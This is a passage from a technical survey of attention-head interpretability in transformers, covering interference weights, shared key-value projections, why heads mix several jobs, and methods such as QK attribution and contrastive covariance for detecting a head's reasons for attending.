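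A large query-key weight may have no effect on attention. Elhage and colleagues warn that these weights are not comparable between different queries and that there is no clearly right way to normalise them. This is partly because attention depends only on differences between scores. A destination feature that raises the score of every source by 3 would look important in a table of pair weights but would not change attention.

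Bushnaq and colleagues faced a related problem when they tried to locate their rank-one weight pieces in particular heads. Most of the query and key pieces had some weight in every head of their layer, and none was confined to a single head. They treat this as only weak evidence that several heads share a computation. A query piece can have weight in a head and still have little effect there, for example if nothing on the key side of that head matches it.

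Superposition adds many more weights of this kind. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) point out in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* that if features overlap, the weights between them have to overlap too. Researchers who compute the weight between every pair of features therefore find connections between unrelated features. These *interference weights* are part of the model's computation, but they don't help the model and may make its predictions slightly worse.

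In the worked example, suppose an unrelated destination feature h has a dot product of 0.1 with g. With W_QK / √d_head equal to 4 g m^T, the pair of h and m has a weight of 0.4. When h is present without g, it raises a dish's share of the attention only from 0.20 to 0.27, compared with 0.93 for a real match. Someone looking only at the weight could mistake h for a second reason to attend to dishes.

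The simplest toy model in the note compresses 100 features into 20 dimensions and is trained to reconstruct them. Each feature should ideally connect only to itself, so most other connections are interference. Olah and colleagues estimated how much each connection mattered by removing it and measuring the change in the model's error. They also trained a second copy from a different random start. The real weights were clearly positive in both copies, but the interference weights in one copy were unrelated to those in the other.

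Researchers can't just ignore small weights, because real weights and interference weights overlapped in size in a more elaborate toy model, and Olah and colleagues had seen signs of the same overlap in an earlier study of a small language model. Removing connections one by one is also impractical in a large model, since ten million features form 100 trillion ordered pairs. Estimates that need less computation, such as a connection's average effect over many texts, may be good enough to find the most important real weights.

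The note is informal and asks readers to have low confidence in all its claims, and its toy models contain no attention heads. Still, the pair weights d_i^T W_QK d_j and u_m^T W_OV d_j are weights between overlapping features, so there is good reason to expect interference in both. Counting the nonzero entries in either table would then exaggerate how many jobs a head has. But interference weights may matter on unusual inputs. One hypothesis is that they help cause adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes chosen to make a model fail.

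### What ties the two sides together

Although W_K and W_V are separate, they multiply the same source vector, so anything an earlier layer adds to this vector is available to both the key and the value. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) gives the standard names for the ways one head can affect a later one. In Q-composition and K-composition, the earlier head's output changes the later head's queries or keys, which changes where that head attends. In V-composition, the earlier head's output changes what the later head moves.

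The shared source vector can also create correlations that the weights do not require. If most dishes in a collection of texts are French, a head that attends to dishes will usually have "French" available to write.

In grouped-query attention, which *Attention Mechanisms Through the Lens of Numerical Methods* (2026) calls "all but ubiquitous" in modern open models, the heads in a group share W_K and W_V. They can match only on source properties that the shared W_K preserves, and can write only those that the shared W_V preserves. If the heads match on different properties, W_K has to preserve them all, so its weights will look more mixed than any one head's use of them. This sharing ties heads to one another but leaves keys and values as separate as before.

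Multi-head latent attention ties keys to values as well. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes it as a joint compression of the two, which saves memory because the model stores one short vector per token instead of full keys and values for every head. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) gives the steps, which in simplified notation are

c_s = W_D x_s

key = W_UK c_s, value = W_UV c_s

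If W_D discards a property, no head in the layer can use it in its values, and the keys can use it only through a small extra part that handles position. *Tensor Product Attention Is All You Need* (2025) shows that the model computes this part directly from the layer's input. Keys and values can still use different parts of c_s because W_UK and W_UV are different matrices.

Kayyam, Madan Gopal and Lewis (2026), in *Do Transformers Need Three Projections?*, tested the more drastic step of making keys and values identical. The two sides then become

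W_QK = W_Q^T W_K, W_OV = W_O W_K

Even here, a head can attend based on one property and write another. It could store "dish" in one dimension of the key and "French" in another, with W_Q using only the "dish" dimension and W_O only the "French" dimension. But the properties used for matching and those used for writing must then share d_head dimensions, whereas in a standard head each group has its own d_head dimensions.

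Sharing keys and values made language models only slightly worse at prediction. It increased perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by 3.1% in models with 300 million parameters and by 2.48% in models with 1.2 billion. Making queries and keys identical increased perplexity by 4.9% in the smaller models, and using one projection for queries, keys and values increased it by 25.4%. Kayyam and colleagues suggest that sharing keys and values has a small effect because values may be less important than people assume, or because keys may have enough room for both roles, and the results fit both explanations.

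Kayyam and colleagues' ordinary models already had similar key and value matrices, with a cosine similarity of 0.73, compared with 0.42 for queries and keys. They interpret this as redundancy, but it does not show that heads match on the same features they write. If the cosine similarity compares the matrices entry by entry, it is also an imprecise measure of what the heads do, because rotating a standard head's queries and keys together changes W_K without changing any attention score.

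Large models now share keys and values too. According to Sebastian Raschka's *Gemma 4 Architecture and Benchmark Notes*, Google's 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 does so in the ten of its 60 layers that attend over the whole context. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) also compresses groups of neighbouring tokens into single entries. Each entry acts as both key and value for all the query heads in a layer, so a head may read a blend of several tokens from one entry.

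DeepSeek-V4 is also an exception to the rule that the source alone determines the direction of its contribution. The model rotates part of each head's output according to the destination's position, so destination tokens at different distances receive different vectors from the same entry. A later layer might be able to read the distance from this, but the output still doesn't record which features matched.

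In *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the destination and source vectors can come from different depths of the model. Its later layers (the decoder) compute long-range attention using keys and values taken from the output of an earlier stack (the encoder), and several layers share these keys and values. A decoder head's query reflects the current layer, but its long-range keys and values don't include anything the decoder has since added at the source.

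## How each kind of mixing arises

No published study seems to have followed a mixed head in a large language model through training to find out what made it mixed. Researchers have proposed causes based on counts of dimensions, the arithmetic of the softmax, and small models trained on artificial tasks. This is good evidence that a cause could produce mixing, but much weaker evidence of how often it does so in real models.

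### Few heads with room to spare

The simplest proposed cause is that a language model has to move far more kinds of information than it has heads, while many reasons for attending need only a few of a head's dimensions. The correct letter heads in Chinchilla, for example, did most of their matching in three dimensions. *Transformer Normalisation Layers and the Independence of Semantic Subspaces* (2024) notes that a head can find the previous token using only a subspace that encodes position. If a head with 128 query-key dimensions attended for only one reason, and that reason needed three dimensions, the other 125 would be left over.

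Luger and colleagues make a related argument based on how rare a job is. Earlier work had identified a head in Claude 3.5 Haiku that picks the answer to multiple-choice questions, but none of the head's strongest examples in ordinary text were multiple-choice questions. This didn't surprise them, because such questions are a small part of the data and a model is unlikely to dedicate a whole head to them. A head that does a rare job therefore probably does other things too. But they suspect that this head's multiple-choice work is one case of a broader job, in which case the head is not polysemantic.

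There is some evidence that heads leave some of their capacity unused. Jamil and Kapadia (2026), in *The Routing and Filtering Structure of Attention*, analysed 1,776 heads in five pretrained transformers. They split each head's query-key interactions into a symmetric part, in which A matches B as strongly as B matches A, and a skew-symmetric part, in which the two matches have opposite signs. The skew-symmetric part, which they call routing, had a low rank, well below what the weights allowed. They also trained models at six sizes, from 7 million to 355 million parameters, with a redesigned form of attention that keeps the two parts separate. At every size, routing had an effective rank of 2 in the first layer and a higher rank in deeper layers.

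These results support the premise of the economy argument but make its conclusion less certain. If spare dimensions were enough for a head to take on more jobs, training should have filled them. The measurements are inconclusive, though, because the symmetric part may use some of those dimensions and a low rank doesn't rule out several small jobs.

A head may even be able to respond to more things than it has dimensions. A singular value decomposition writes W_QK as a sum of r rank-one terms,

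W_QK = σ_1 u_1 v_1^T + … + σ_r u_r v_r^T

where r is the rank, each u_k is a query direction, each v_k is a key direction, and the singular value σ_k gives the strength of the term. If the vectors that a head has to match were exactly orthogonal, each match could have a term to itself. *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* (2024) suggests that training instead makes them nearly orthogonal. Each vector would then be a combination of a few terms, and the head could attend to more than r different subspaces. This is a hypothesis about training, and it carries the usual price of interference.

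A head can also save dimensions by merging features. Features for different kinds of relevant content are nearly orthogonal in the residual stream, but Luger and colleagues found that the answer-selection head's W_K maps them close together. Matching ten such features may take few more dimensions than matching one, but the head can then no longer distinguish between them.

Economy would be a stronger explanation if training also penalised the use of separate heads. Weight decay, one common penalty, is neutral between combining jobs in one head and separating them. It penalises the sum of the squared weights. The smallest sum that can produce a given W_QK is proportional to its nuclear norm, the sum of its singular values, and the same is true of W_OV. Suppose there are N unrelated jobs, each with one match and one mapping of strength 1, all in orthogonal directions. If one head does them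 all, W_QK and W_OV each have a nuclear norm of N, for a total of 2N. If N heads do one job each, both matrices in each head have a nuclear norm of 1, and the total is again 2N.

A note on the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic publishes its interpretability research, proposes a penalty that does separate unrelated jobs. The aim is to break a trained model's heads into simpler ones. For each head the penalty is

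[nuclear norm of W_QK × nuclear norm of W_OV]^β, with β between 1/2 and 1

With four unrelated jobs and β = 0.75, the penalty is (4 × 4)^0.75 = 8 for one shared head but only 4 in total for four separate heads. An induction head that handles four tokens also has a penalty of 8, but splitting it into rank-one heads would raise the total to 16, because any of the four tokens can follow any of the four, which makes 16 combinations with a penalty of 1 each. The penalty therefore favors splitting unrelated associations across heads and keeping a general rule in one head. Ordinary training includes no such term, so it lacks a comparable pressure to keep unrelated jobs apart.

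### Why the query-key side tolerates mixing

Two families of matches can share W_QK with little harm if they rarely compete at the same destination token. If each family has a match at 1% of destination tokens, independently of the other, then only 1% of the tokens where the first has a match also have one from the second. Some families can't compete at all, such as the line-width head's matches for years and for line breaks, because no destination token is both a year and a line break.

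If the families' directions overlap, each will cause weak false matches for the other. The softmax suppresses these. Suppose the intended source scores 6, after the division by √d_head, and there are 20 other tokens, or distractors. If the distractors all score 0, the intended source receives

e^6 / (e^6 + 20) = 403 / 423 ≈ 0.95

of the attention. Now suppose interference lifts every distractor to 1. The share becomes

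e^6 / (e^6 + 20e) = 403 / 458 ≈ 0.88

Each distractor now has a sixth of the intended source's score, but together the distractors receive only another 7% of the attention. If attention were proportional to the scores, the intended source would receive 6/26 of it, or 0.23.

This protection works only against weak matches. A single distractor that also scores 6, with the other 19 at 0, reduces the intended share to 0.49. The protection also weakens in long texts, because every extra token receives a little attention. With 2,000 distractors at 0, the intended source needs a score of about 10.5 to receive 0.95. Larger weights can produce that score, but they also increase the interference. If each distractor still scores a sixth as much as the intended source, or nearly 1.8, the intended share falls to 0.77. A mixed query-key side that works well over a paragraph may therefore work less well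 over a long document.

How large should false matches be? Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023) includes a short calculation by Chris Olah for weights between overlapping features. If one weight connects features i and j, and another connects k and l, the interference between them is

(d_i · d_k)(d_j · d_l)

which is the overlap on one side multiplied by the overlap on the other. Suppose a head has a real match of strength 6, and unrelated features overlap with the matched ones by 0.1. A pair in which both features are wrong scores 6 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.06. A pair in which only one is wrong scores 0.6. Both are below the interference in the example above. Several such pairs can be active at once, however, and their scores add up if they have the same sign.

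The arithmetic holds for any softmax head, but there is less evidence that trained heads use it. Lee and colleagues' toy heads did compress two matches when they ran out of dimensions. Jamil and Kapadia's work also provides an indirect hint. When they replaced the first seven layers of attention in their redesigned 125-million-parameter model with a linear version, perplexity rose by less than 5%, whereas standard attention collapsed under the same change. That would be expected if standard heads depend on the softmax to discard weak matches, but heads trained with a softmax might fail without it for other reasons.

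### Why the output-value side mixes differently

A source token has many features at once. "Tacos" is a plural noun, a food and a Spanish loanword, and it may also be the first item in a list. Once a head attends to the token, it can move several of these features without a second attention pattern. One previous-token head can therefore supply unrelated facts about the previous token to several later computations, whereas separate heads would each have to compute the same attention pattern. If this reasoning is right, heads that attend for one reason will often write several kinds of content. This is plausible but remains a conjecture about how real models allocate their heads.

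The cost is that the destination can't request the plural and leave out the food, since it affects only how strongly the head writes.

Interference also behaves differently on the output-value side, where it stays proportional to the overlap between features. Suppose an unwanted feature at the attended token overlaps by 1/6 with the feature that W_OV is meant to copy. With an attention weight of 0.95, the head writes the wanted content at a strength of 0.95 when the wanted feature is present, and a false copy at 0.95/6, or about 0.16, when only the unwanted feature is present. On the query-key side, false scores one-sixth the size of the intended score made little difference to where the head read.

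Small overlaps can also add up. If 25 unwanted features are active at the source, each with an overlap of 0.1 and a random sign, their combined effect is typically about 0.1 × √25 = 0.5, half the strength of a real feature. The head has no threshold that would remove this combined effect.

Later layers can do some of this filtering. An MLP neuron with a threshold of 0.3 filters out a false copy at 0.16 but not one at 0.5. The toy networks of Elhage, Hume and colleagues fit this explanation, since they stored extra features only when a nonlinear step followed. W_OV is linear, so storing overlapping content in it probably helps only because the rest of the model is nonlinear. If so, unwanted content should do more damage in the last few layers, where fewer nonlinear steps remain to remove it.

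### Training constrains only the sum

In the arguments so far, mixing is a response to scarcity. Mixing could also arise because the training task does not favour a clean division of labour over a messy one. To test this, researchers need a task where they know what the attention layer should compute.

*Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) uses sequences from Mess3, a simple random process with three hidden states and three symbols. Each state tends to emit its own symbol, and at every step the process moves to each of the other two states with probability x. To predict the next symbol as well as possible, a model must track the probability of each hidden state given the symbols so far.

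An attention head can't update these probabilities one symbol at a time, because it processes all the source tokens in parallel. It can, however, add a separate correction for each earlier token. The researchers worked out what the best such sum would be. The correction from a token n steps back should shrink in proportion to

(1 − 3x)^n

With x = 0.15, each step back multiplies the correction by 0.55. The trained transformer closely matched the prediction. Its attention fell at this rate with distance, almost regardless of which symbols were present. Its value vectors formed three clusters, one per symbol, at the corners of a triangle. The query-key side handled distance, and the output-value side handled the evidence each symbol gives about the hidden state.

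When x is greater than 1/3, 1 − 3x is negative, so the corrections must alternate in sign. Attention weights can't be negative, so a single head with this kind of distance-based attention can't produce the alternation. Two heads can produce it if one attends to tokens an even number of steps back, and the other attends to tokens an odd number of steps back and has a W_OV of the opposite sign. Piotrowski and colleagues report that multi-head attention handles such cases through a sum of specialised heads. Someone who examined one of the two heads would see only half of the computation.

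Suppose each token carries information about two independent processes of this kind. If both need the same rate of decay, one head could handle them with a single attention pattern, writing two unrelated kinds of content. If they need different rates, the obvious solution would be to use separate heads.

Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, found that transformers give each factor of this kind its own subspace, at right angles to the others. This loses nothing when the factors are conditionally independent, and the number of dimensions grows only linearly with the number of factors. It would grow exponentially if the model represented every combination of hidden states. Five factors with three states each have 243 combinations, which need 242 dimensions because their probabilities sum to one. Separate subspaces need only two dimensions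 per factor, or 10 in total.

It would be natural to expect separate heads as well. *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?*, a study presented in 2026 at the machine-learning conference ICML, tested this on transformers trained on factored processes. The theory specifies the update that each factor needs, so the researchers could compare what the heads did with a known target. If P_k is the projection onto the subspace of factor k, the heads together must satisfy

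Σ_h a_h(t,s) P_k W_OV,h x_s = the update that factor k needs from source s

where h runs over the heads. The table below compares two ways of doing so in a small made-up example with three source tokens. The upper two rows are the attention patterns that the two factors need, and the lower two are the patterns of two mixed heads.

| | Current token | One back | Two back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needed by factor 1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
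| Needed by factor 2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Head A | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Head B | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

The mixed heads produce the same total output as a clean solution, in which each factor has its own head with the attention pattern it requires. For factor 1, let W_OV multiply the content by 1.5 in head A and by −0.5 in head B. At the current token this gives 1.5 × 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6, and the other two columns also match the pattern that factor 1 requires. For factor 2, the multipliers are −0.5 in head A and 1.5 in head B. Each head therefore writes information about both factors, and neither head has the attention pattern that either factor requires. Weight decay would somewhat favour the clean solution, because the mixed one needs larger output weights.

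In the trained models, some heads specialised in one factor, some contributed to several, and some combined with others to implement a single factor. The arrangement depended on the number of heads, the course of training, and the spectrum of the process, meaning the eigenvalues that set its rates of decay. To recover the target from mixed heads, the study introduces *effective subspace attention*, which combines the attention patterns with what W_OV writes in one factor's subspace. In the table, this means calculating 1.5A − 0.5B, which recovers the first row.

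This is the best evidence that training can produce mixed heads even when the jobs are independent and the model represents them separately. It is less clear how much of the mixing in language models has this cause, because natural text has no known list of independent factors. *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* also points out that a language model head that looks uninterpretable may be polysemantic, may be part of a computation spread over several heads, or may look uninterpretable only because the analyst chose the wrong units.

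### One job divided among heads

In 2023, researchers began to ask whether attention heads could share tasks the way neurons share features. Adam Jermyn, Chris Olah and Tom Henighan of Anthropic trained small one-layer transformers on random token sequences in which certain *skip-trigrams* were unusually common. A skip-trigram has the form A … B → C, meaning that if A appeared earlier and the current token is B, C is likely to come next.

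They chose skip-trigrams that all began with the same A but required a different C for each B, and called these *OV-incoherent*. A single head that attends from each B to A would make the same errors as the "keep … in mind" head, because W_OV receives only A. When there were more incompatible skip-trigrams than heads, the trained models spread each one over at least two heads. The researchers interpreted this as *attention head superposition*, in which a model stores more attention behaviours than it has heads.

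Two months later, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023* (2023) revised this interpretation. Tom Conerly, Jermyn and Olah had studied a model with only two heads and found that two were enough for a large number of these skip-trigrams, with no errors. The method works as follows when A is the token "0":

- One head always attends from the current token to itself. It raises the logit of whichever token would complete the skip-trigram, as though "0" had appeared.
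- The other head attends to "0" if it is present and writes nothing. If "0" is absent, it attends to the current token and writes the exact opposite of what the first head writes.

When the text contains "0", only the first head's prediction remains. Otherwise, the two outputs cancel, and the model assigns every next token equal probability. The method avoids the limit on W_OV because a token can attend to itself, in which case W_OV receives the token whose identity matters.

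Conerly and colleagues were no longer certain that "superposition" was the right word, at least in the strict sense of features as directions. The model had used a two-step rule that the researchers had not thought of, rather than fitting many jobs into too few heads. However, trained models did not follow the rule cleanly, and divided the skip-trigrams between the two heads.

In the clean version of the method, neither head is mixed. Each head's output concerns the current token's likely successor, and the second head attends to "0" when it isn't contributing. But anyone who studied the second head alone would see it suppress correct answers and might well misjudge its purpose. The experiment is therefore better evidence that several heads can share a function than that a single head can have more than one.

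Later in 2023, other researchers built a toy task called *OV-coherent*, in which the destination token is always the same. Two signal tokens, each one of 1, 2, 3 or 4, appear earlier in the sequence, and the model has to identify the pair. One head learned to attend to 2 if it was present, otherwise to 3, then 4, then 1. Another learned the reverse order.

These priorities let each head rule out some pairs. Suppose the signals are 3 and 4. The first head attends to 3, which it would do only if 2 were absent, so it can raise the logits of 3-3, 3-4 and 1-3 but omit 2-3. The second head attends to 4, which it would do only if 1 were absent, so it can raise 4-4, 3-4 and 2-4 but omit 1-4. The pair 3-4 is the only one that both heads raise. What W_OV writes for 3 therefore makes sense only because W_QK would have attended to 2 first. W_QK and W_OV have separate weights, but training adjusts them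 together.

A single head with four dimensions could also have solved the task. It would attend equally to both signals and raise every pair that contains either one, so the correct pair, which contains both, would be raised the most. Two-head models with enough dimensions for this still learned the divided method. As in the factored processes, the task determined the total output but not each head's share of it.

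Researchers have not yet confirmed that any of this happens in large models. Luger and colleagues suspect that some attention behaviours are spread over several heads, but they know of no confirmed example in a real language model and are unsure whether the toy models capture something that real heads do. Bushnaq and colleagues found that most query and key pieces have weight in every head, but this is at most suggestive evidence.

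### How heads gain and lose roles during training

A mixed head may also owe something to its history, if it takes on a new job before it has dropped an old one. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, tracked individual heads in a two-layer transformer that had only attention layers. They measured how much the model depends on a head's weights having particular values. The measure is

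λ = nβ ( average loss at nearby weights − loss at the trained weights )

where n is the number of text samples and β controls how strongly the procedure favours nearby weights with a low loss. Only the weights of the chosen head vary. A high value means that small changes to the head do a lot of damage, so its weights hold a lot of information about the data.

The heads' curves were similar early in training and then diverged. By the end, values were low for second-layer heads that followed a simple rule, such as induction, and high for those that had memorised many *multigrams* (common sequences of tokens, possibly with gaps). Two induction heads had almost identical values on general text but different values on computer code alone. Ablation showed that the head with the higher value on code did more for patterns with punctuation and special characters, so the two heads had divided induction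 by subject matter.

Some heads changed function during training. To find out how much information the heads held about simple multigrams, Wang and colleagues repeated the measurement on text generated by a one-layer model, which can predict little else. This information began to decline relative to the total at about the stage when previous-token heads formed, and the decline was especially large in a group of first-layer heads that had memorised multigrams.

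For example, removing one of these heads after 8,500 training steps hurt the prediction of one set of multigrams. At the end of training, removing it mainly hurt the prediction of closing brackets, as did removing a particular head in the second layer. The researchers then removed only the first-layer group's influence on that second-layer head. This worsened predictions of nested brackets, starting at about the point in training when they expected the change of role. By the end of training, it barely affected predictions of simple brackets.

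The first-layer heads also began to have more influence on the keys of the second-layer multigram heads, so their outputs helped determine where those heads attended. Wang and colleagues conclude that the first-layer heads lost some of the simple multigrams they had learned as they began to support the second-layer heads.

A head partway through such a change could be doing both jobs, and one that never finished would stay mixed. The study doesn't establish this, because it measures all of a head's weights together and can't show whether the query-key or the output-value side changed first. The models were also tiny by current standards, and the researchers trust the ranking of their estimates more than the exact values.

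Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026), in *Specialization of softmax attention heads*, analysed a simplified model of multi-head attention trained by gradient descent. In this model, none of the heads specialised at first, and then they aligned one after another with the hidden directions that carried the signal.

Sagitova and colleagues set out to explain why some heads specialise in stages while many others remain redundant and learn similar things, a pattern researchers had already seen in practice. This redundancy is a problem for the economy argument, because if a model has heads that duplicate one another, a shortage of heads can't be the whole reason that others do several jobs. Gradient descent may add a new job to whichever head already comes closest to doing it, even when another head is free.

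## Detecting several reasons for attending

To show that a head attends for several reasons, researchers need evidence that it attends to different kinds of tokens in different texts, and that unrelated feature matches cause this. The crudest methods examine only where the head attends. More precise methods split the attention score into parts, and some of these are meant to find the reasons without researchers having to guess them first.

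### Sorting attention patterns

In 2023, researchers studied head 1.4 (layer 1, head 4) of a four-layer transformer with only attention layers. The head had seemed to act as a previous-token head in one part of a prompt and as an induction head in another. They ran the model on 5,000 samples of its training data, a mix of web text and code, and collected about 5 million rows of the head's attention pattern, each containing the weights from one destination token to all its sources. They labelled a row with a simple behaviour if that behaviour alone accounted for at least 95% of the row.

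The most common label was attention to a few preceding tokens. Many rows fitted no label, including about 87% of those at line breaks followed by three or seven spaces. The researchers believed that most of these showed attention to an earlier line break with deeper indentation, for which they had no label. The number of behaviours found therefore depends partly on which ones the researchers thought to look for.

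They then tested whether the model relied on three of the behaviours. For each behaviour, they wrote prompts with an obvious next token, and at the relevant position they made the head attend only to the start of the text.

| Behaviour | Prompts | Correct top prediction, before and after | Mean probability of the correct token, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction | 120 | 93%, 25% | 0.28, 0.09 |
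| Deeper indentation | 50 | 100%, 4% | 0.55, 0.11 |
| Previous token | 50 | 100%, 80% | 0.87, 0.40 |

Redirecting the head's attention at other positions made little difference. The model usually still ranked the correct token first in the previous-token prompts, but its probability fell by more than half. All three behaviours therefore matter to the model's predictions, at least in prompts written to bring them out.

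This is good evidence that the head has several uses, but it doesn't show that it has several mechanisms. The concordance heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku attend from a colour to a fruit and from a sum to one of its terms. Someone sorting patterns would give these two labels, although a single rule may produce both. Sorting can also miss a second mechanism, because a head that reads the same token for two unrelated reasons produces identical attention rows. The researchers who studied head 1.4 made no meaningful progress on understanding how it implements its behaviours.

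### Splitting one score into feature pairs

QK attribution, which Kamath and colleagues applied to Claude 3.5 Haiku, explains a single attention decision by means of the feature-pair expansion. It has three steps:

1. Find the heads that matter. For a source feature that influences a destination feature, calculate how much of the influence each head carried. This is the product of the two activations, the weight that W_OV gives to the pair, and the attention weight a(t,s).
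2. Choose one of these heads and expand its score into products of destination-side and source-side parts. If the model normalises its vectors first, treat the normalisation as a fixed scaling for this text.
3. Sort the products by size and read the descriptions of the features in the largest ones.

The first step would be impractical if the two features were many layers apart, because the number of routes through successive heads grows exponentially with the number of layers. Kamath and colleagues avoided this by training an SAE at every layer, so any route between adjacent layers passes through at most one head.

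In the "Aunt Mary Sue" text, the cross terms between the match on "Mary" and the match on names of aunts and uncles are weak, which rules out a single broad match. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the two matches contribute 3 and 2. If one query direction and one key direction produced both, every entry in the table of products would be a row strength times a column strength, so the two cross terms would multiply to 6. Both cross terms can be near zero only if the head uses at least two independent directions.

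A list of products only breaks down the attention score, so researchers also need to test whether the model depends on the largest products. In a simpler text, the model completes a second mention of "Aunt" with "Sally". Kamath and colleagues chose the heads that carried "Sally" forward, roughly 3% to 10% of all heads. They then removed the "name of aunt or uncle" features from the "Sally" token, but only where these heads computed their attention scores. This left the values unchanged, so the experiment tested only the query-key side. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts instead.

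A similar test used a French prompt asking for the opposite of "petit" (small), which the model completes with "grand" (large). Weakening the "opposite" features in the queries made the model predict words such as "peu" and "faible", which are closer to synonyms of "petit". Weakening "adjective" features in the keys had a similar but smaller effect.

*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes a related case in a model that had extra training to make its attention sparse. A few of the model's heads help turn "large" into "small". The five features that most activated one head's query concerned large quantities, comparisons, and opposition or contrast. Several cues therefore contribute to a single query even after training for sparsity, although they all seem to serve the same task.

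Attribution can also show that a head attends to certain features largely regardless of the destination. When Claude 3.5 Haiku answered a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the heads that read the chosen option responded to a "correct answer" feature in the keys. Part of the score came from this feature's interaction with the constant in the query. Kamath and colleagues infer that the heads always favour correct answers, and do so more strongly when the context calls for a choice between options. This is consistent with Luger and colleagues' suspicion that their answer-selection head does more than handle multiple choice.

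### What an attribution leaves out

Attention depends only on differences between scores, so some parts of an attribution have no effect on it. Liu and Deng split the score into four parts: query features with key features, query features with the key's constant, the query's constant with key features, and the query's constant with the key's constant. Leaving aside normalisation and rotary embeddings, the two parts that include the key's constant are the same for every source, so the softmax cancels them.

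The other two parts also need comparison across sources. A head may attend to one token because a negative interaction has lowered another token's score. Kamath and colleagues can calculate such interactions at every position, but they had no automatic way to find the important ones and searched by hand. Friedman and colleagues had the same difficulty when writing rules for GPT-2 small. They note that the number of interactions behind one score can grow with the square of the number of features, and that future rules will need to describe the balance between positive and negative interactions.

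Rotary position embeddings add information that isn't in the residual stream. If a text contains several titles followed by names, the token "Sally" should attend to the nearest title, but the features alone may not explain how the head attends to that one. Kamath and colleagues left this question for later work.

The SAE's error is a bigger problem for attention scores than for quantities that depend on only one vector. If the features account for 80% of what W_QK reads at both the destination and the source, and the losses are proportional, products of two features account for only 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the score. Errors also limited the multiple-choice analysis by hiding the inputs from other tokens that would have explained how the "correct answer" features arose.

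Finally, an attribution describes one instance of attention in one text. Kamath and colleagues named heads after their role in the prompt they were studying, and did not expect a head to have only that role in other texts. To count a head's reasons for attending, researchers would have to repeat the procedure on many texts and group the results. They would then face the earlier problem of deciding which matches are related.

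### Contrasting matches with mismatches

Lee and colleagues developed a method that needs no SAE, called contrastive covariance. The researcher chooses a property in advance and compares sources that match the query on this property with sources that don't. For each query q, let k⁺ be the key of a matching source and k⁻ the key of a source that differs in the chosen property but is otherwise the same. The method calculates

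ΔC = average of q (k⁺)^T − average of q (k⁻)^T = average of q (k⁺ − k⁻)^T

Each average is a d_head × d_head table showing how the entries of the query vary with the entries of the key. Subtracting one average from the other should leave only the part due to the chosen property.

The toy task shows why this works. Each source contains two hidden variables, z_1 and z_2, and a label. The destination contains the two variables of one source, in a different encoding, and the head has to find that source and report its label. Leaving out noise and the label, the vectors are

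x_s = A_1 z_1 + A_2 z_2, x_t = B_1 z_1* + B_2 z_2*

where the stars mark the values belonging to the correct source. To isolate the first variable, the researcher gives k⁺ the value z_1* and k⁻ some other value z_1′, and gives both keys the same z_2. The second variable then cancels in the difference:

k⁺ − k⁻ = W_K A_1 (z_1* − z_1′)

The query still contains z_2*, but this is independent of the difference and has mean zero, so its contribution averages out. What remains is

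ΔC = W_Q B_1 M A_1^T W_K^T, where M = average of z_1* (z_1* − z_1′)^T

If z_1 has r_1 independent entries, then M has rank r_1, and so does ΔC if the head preserves all of those entries. A singular value decomposition of ΔC then gives the directions that the variable occupies in the queries and in the keys. Lee and colleagues estimated the rank as the smallest number of singular values whose squares add up to at least 99% of the total for all singular values.

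A high rank doesn't prove that the head uses the property. The average difference in score between matching and mismatching sources, before the division by √d_head, is the sum of the diagonal entries of ΔC. If the query stores a variable in its first entry and the key stores it in its second, ΔC has a large off-diagonal entry and a rank of 1, but the variable adds nothing to the score. It therefore matters that Lee and colleagues found the queries and keys aligned and tested the recovered directions by swapping parts of the keys.

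They trained single heads with a head dimension of 8 or 16 to choose among 16 sources. When the two variables fitted comfortably within the head dimension, the method recovered both ranks. Swapping two keys' components in both recovered subspaces moved all the attention from one source to the other, while swaps in random subspaces of the same size had a smaller effect. This comparison becomes less informative as the subspaces approach the full head dimension, because a random swap then replaces nearly the whole key.

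The method failed when the variables' combined ranks exceeded the head dimension. With a head dimension of 8, for example, two variables of rank 6 would need 12 dimensions. The heads mixed the variables to fit them in, and the recovered ranks no longer matched the true ones. In the version of the task where each entry was either 1 or −1, the heads still reached 99% accuracy, so the wrong ranks could not be detected from performance. The method would misread a real head that packs several reasons for attending into too little space.

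### Two reasons or two cues?

The same method produced the two subspaces in Llama 3.1-8B Instruct described earlier, one for the order of the object-box pairs and one for the object's name. To isolate order, Lee and colleagues always asked about the same object and shuffled its position. To isolate the name, they paired each prompt with a copy that asked about a different object. Nine heads passed their filter of attending to the correct box at least 30% of the time. The order subspace also worked on objects not used to find it. For both subspaces, the rank levelled off as they used more pairs, which suggests that the rank reflects the head and not just the number of objects in the prompt.

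They also divided each score into a part due to order, a part due to the word and a remainder, by projecting the query onto the order subspace and then projecting what was left onto the word subspace. The sequence matters if the subspaces overlap, because anything they share is counted as part of the first. In one worked example, the head relied more on the word, although that may only be because the word subspace has more dimensions. The two subspaces left a substantial remainder unexplained. Order also gave some score to one wrong box, and the word gave some to a different wrong box.

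These mistakes are evidence that the head computes the cues at least partly separately. But every prompt used both cues, so they still look like two cues for one task. A prompt that asked for the third box without naming an object would better test whether the order subspace can direct attention by itself.

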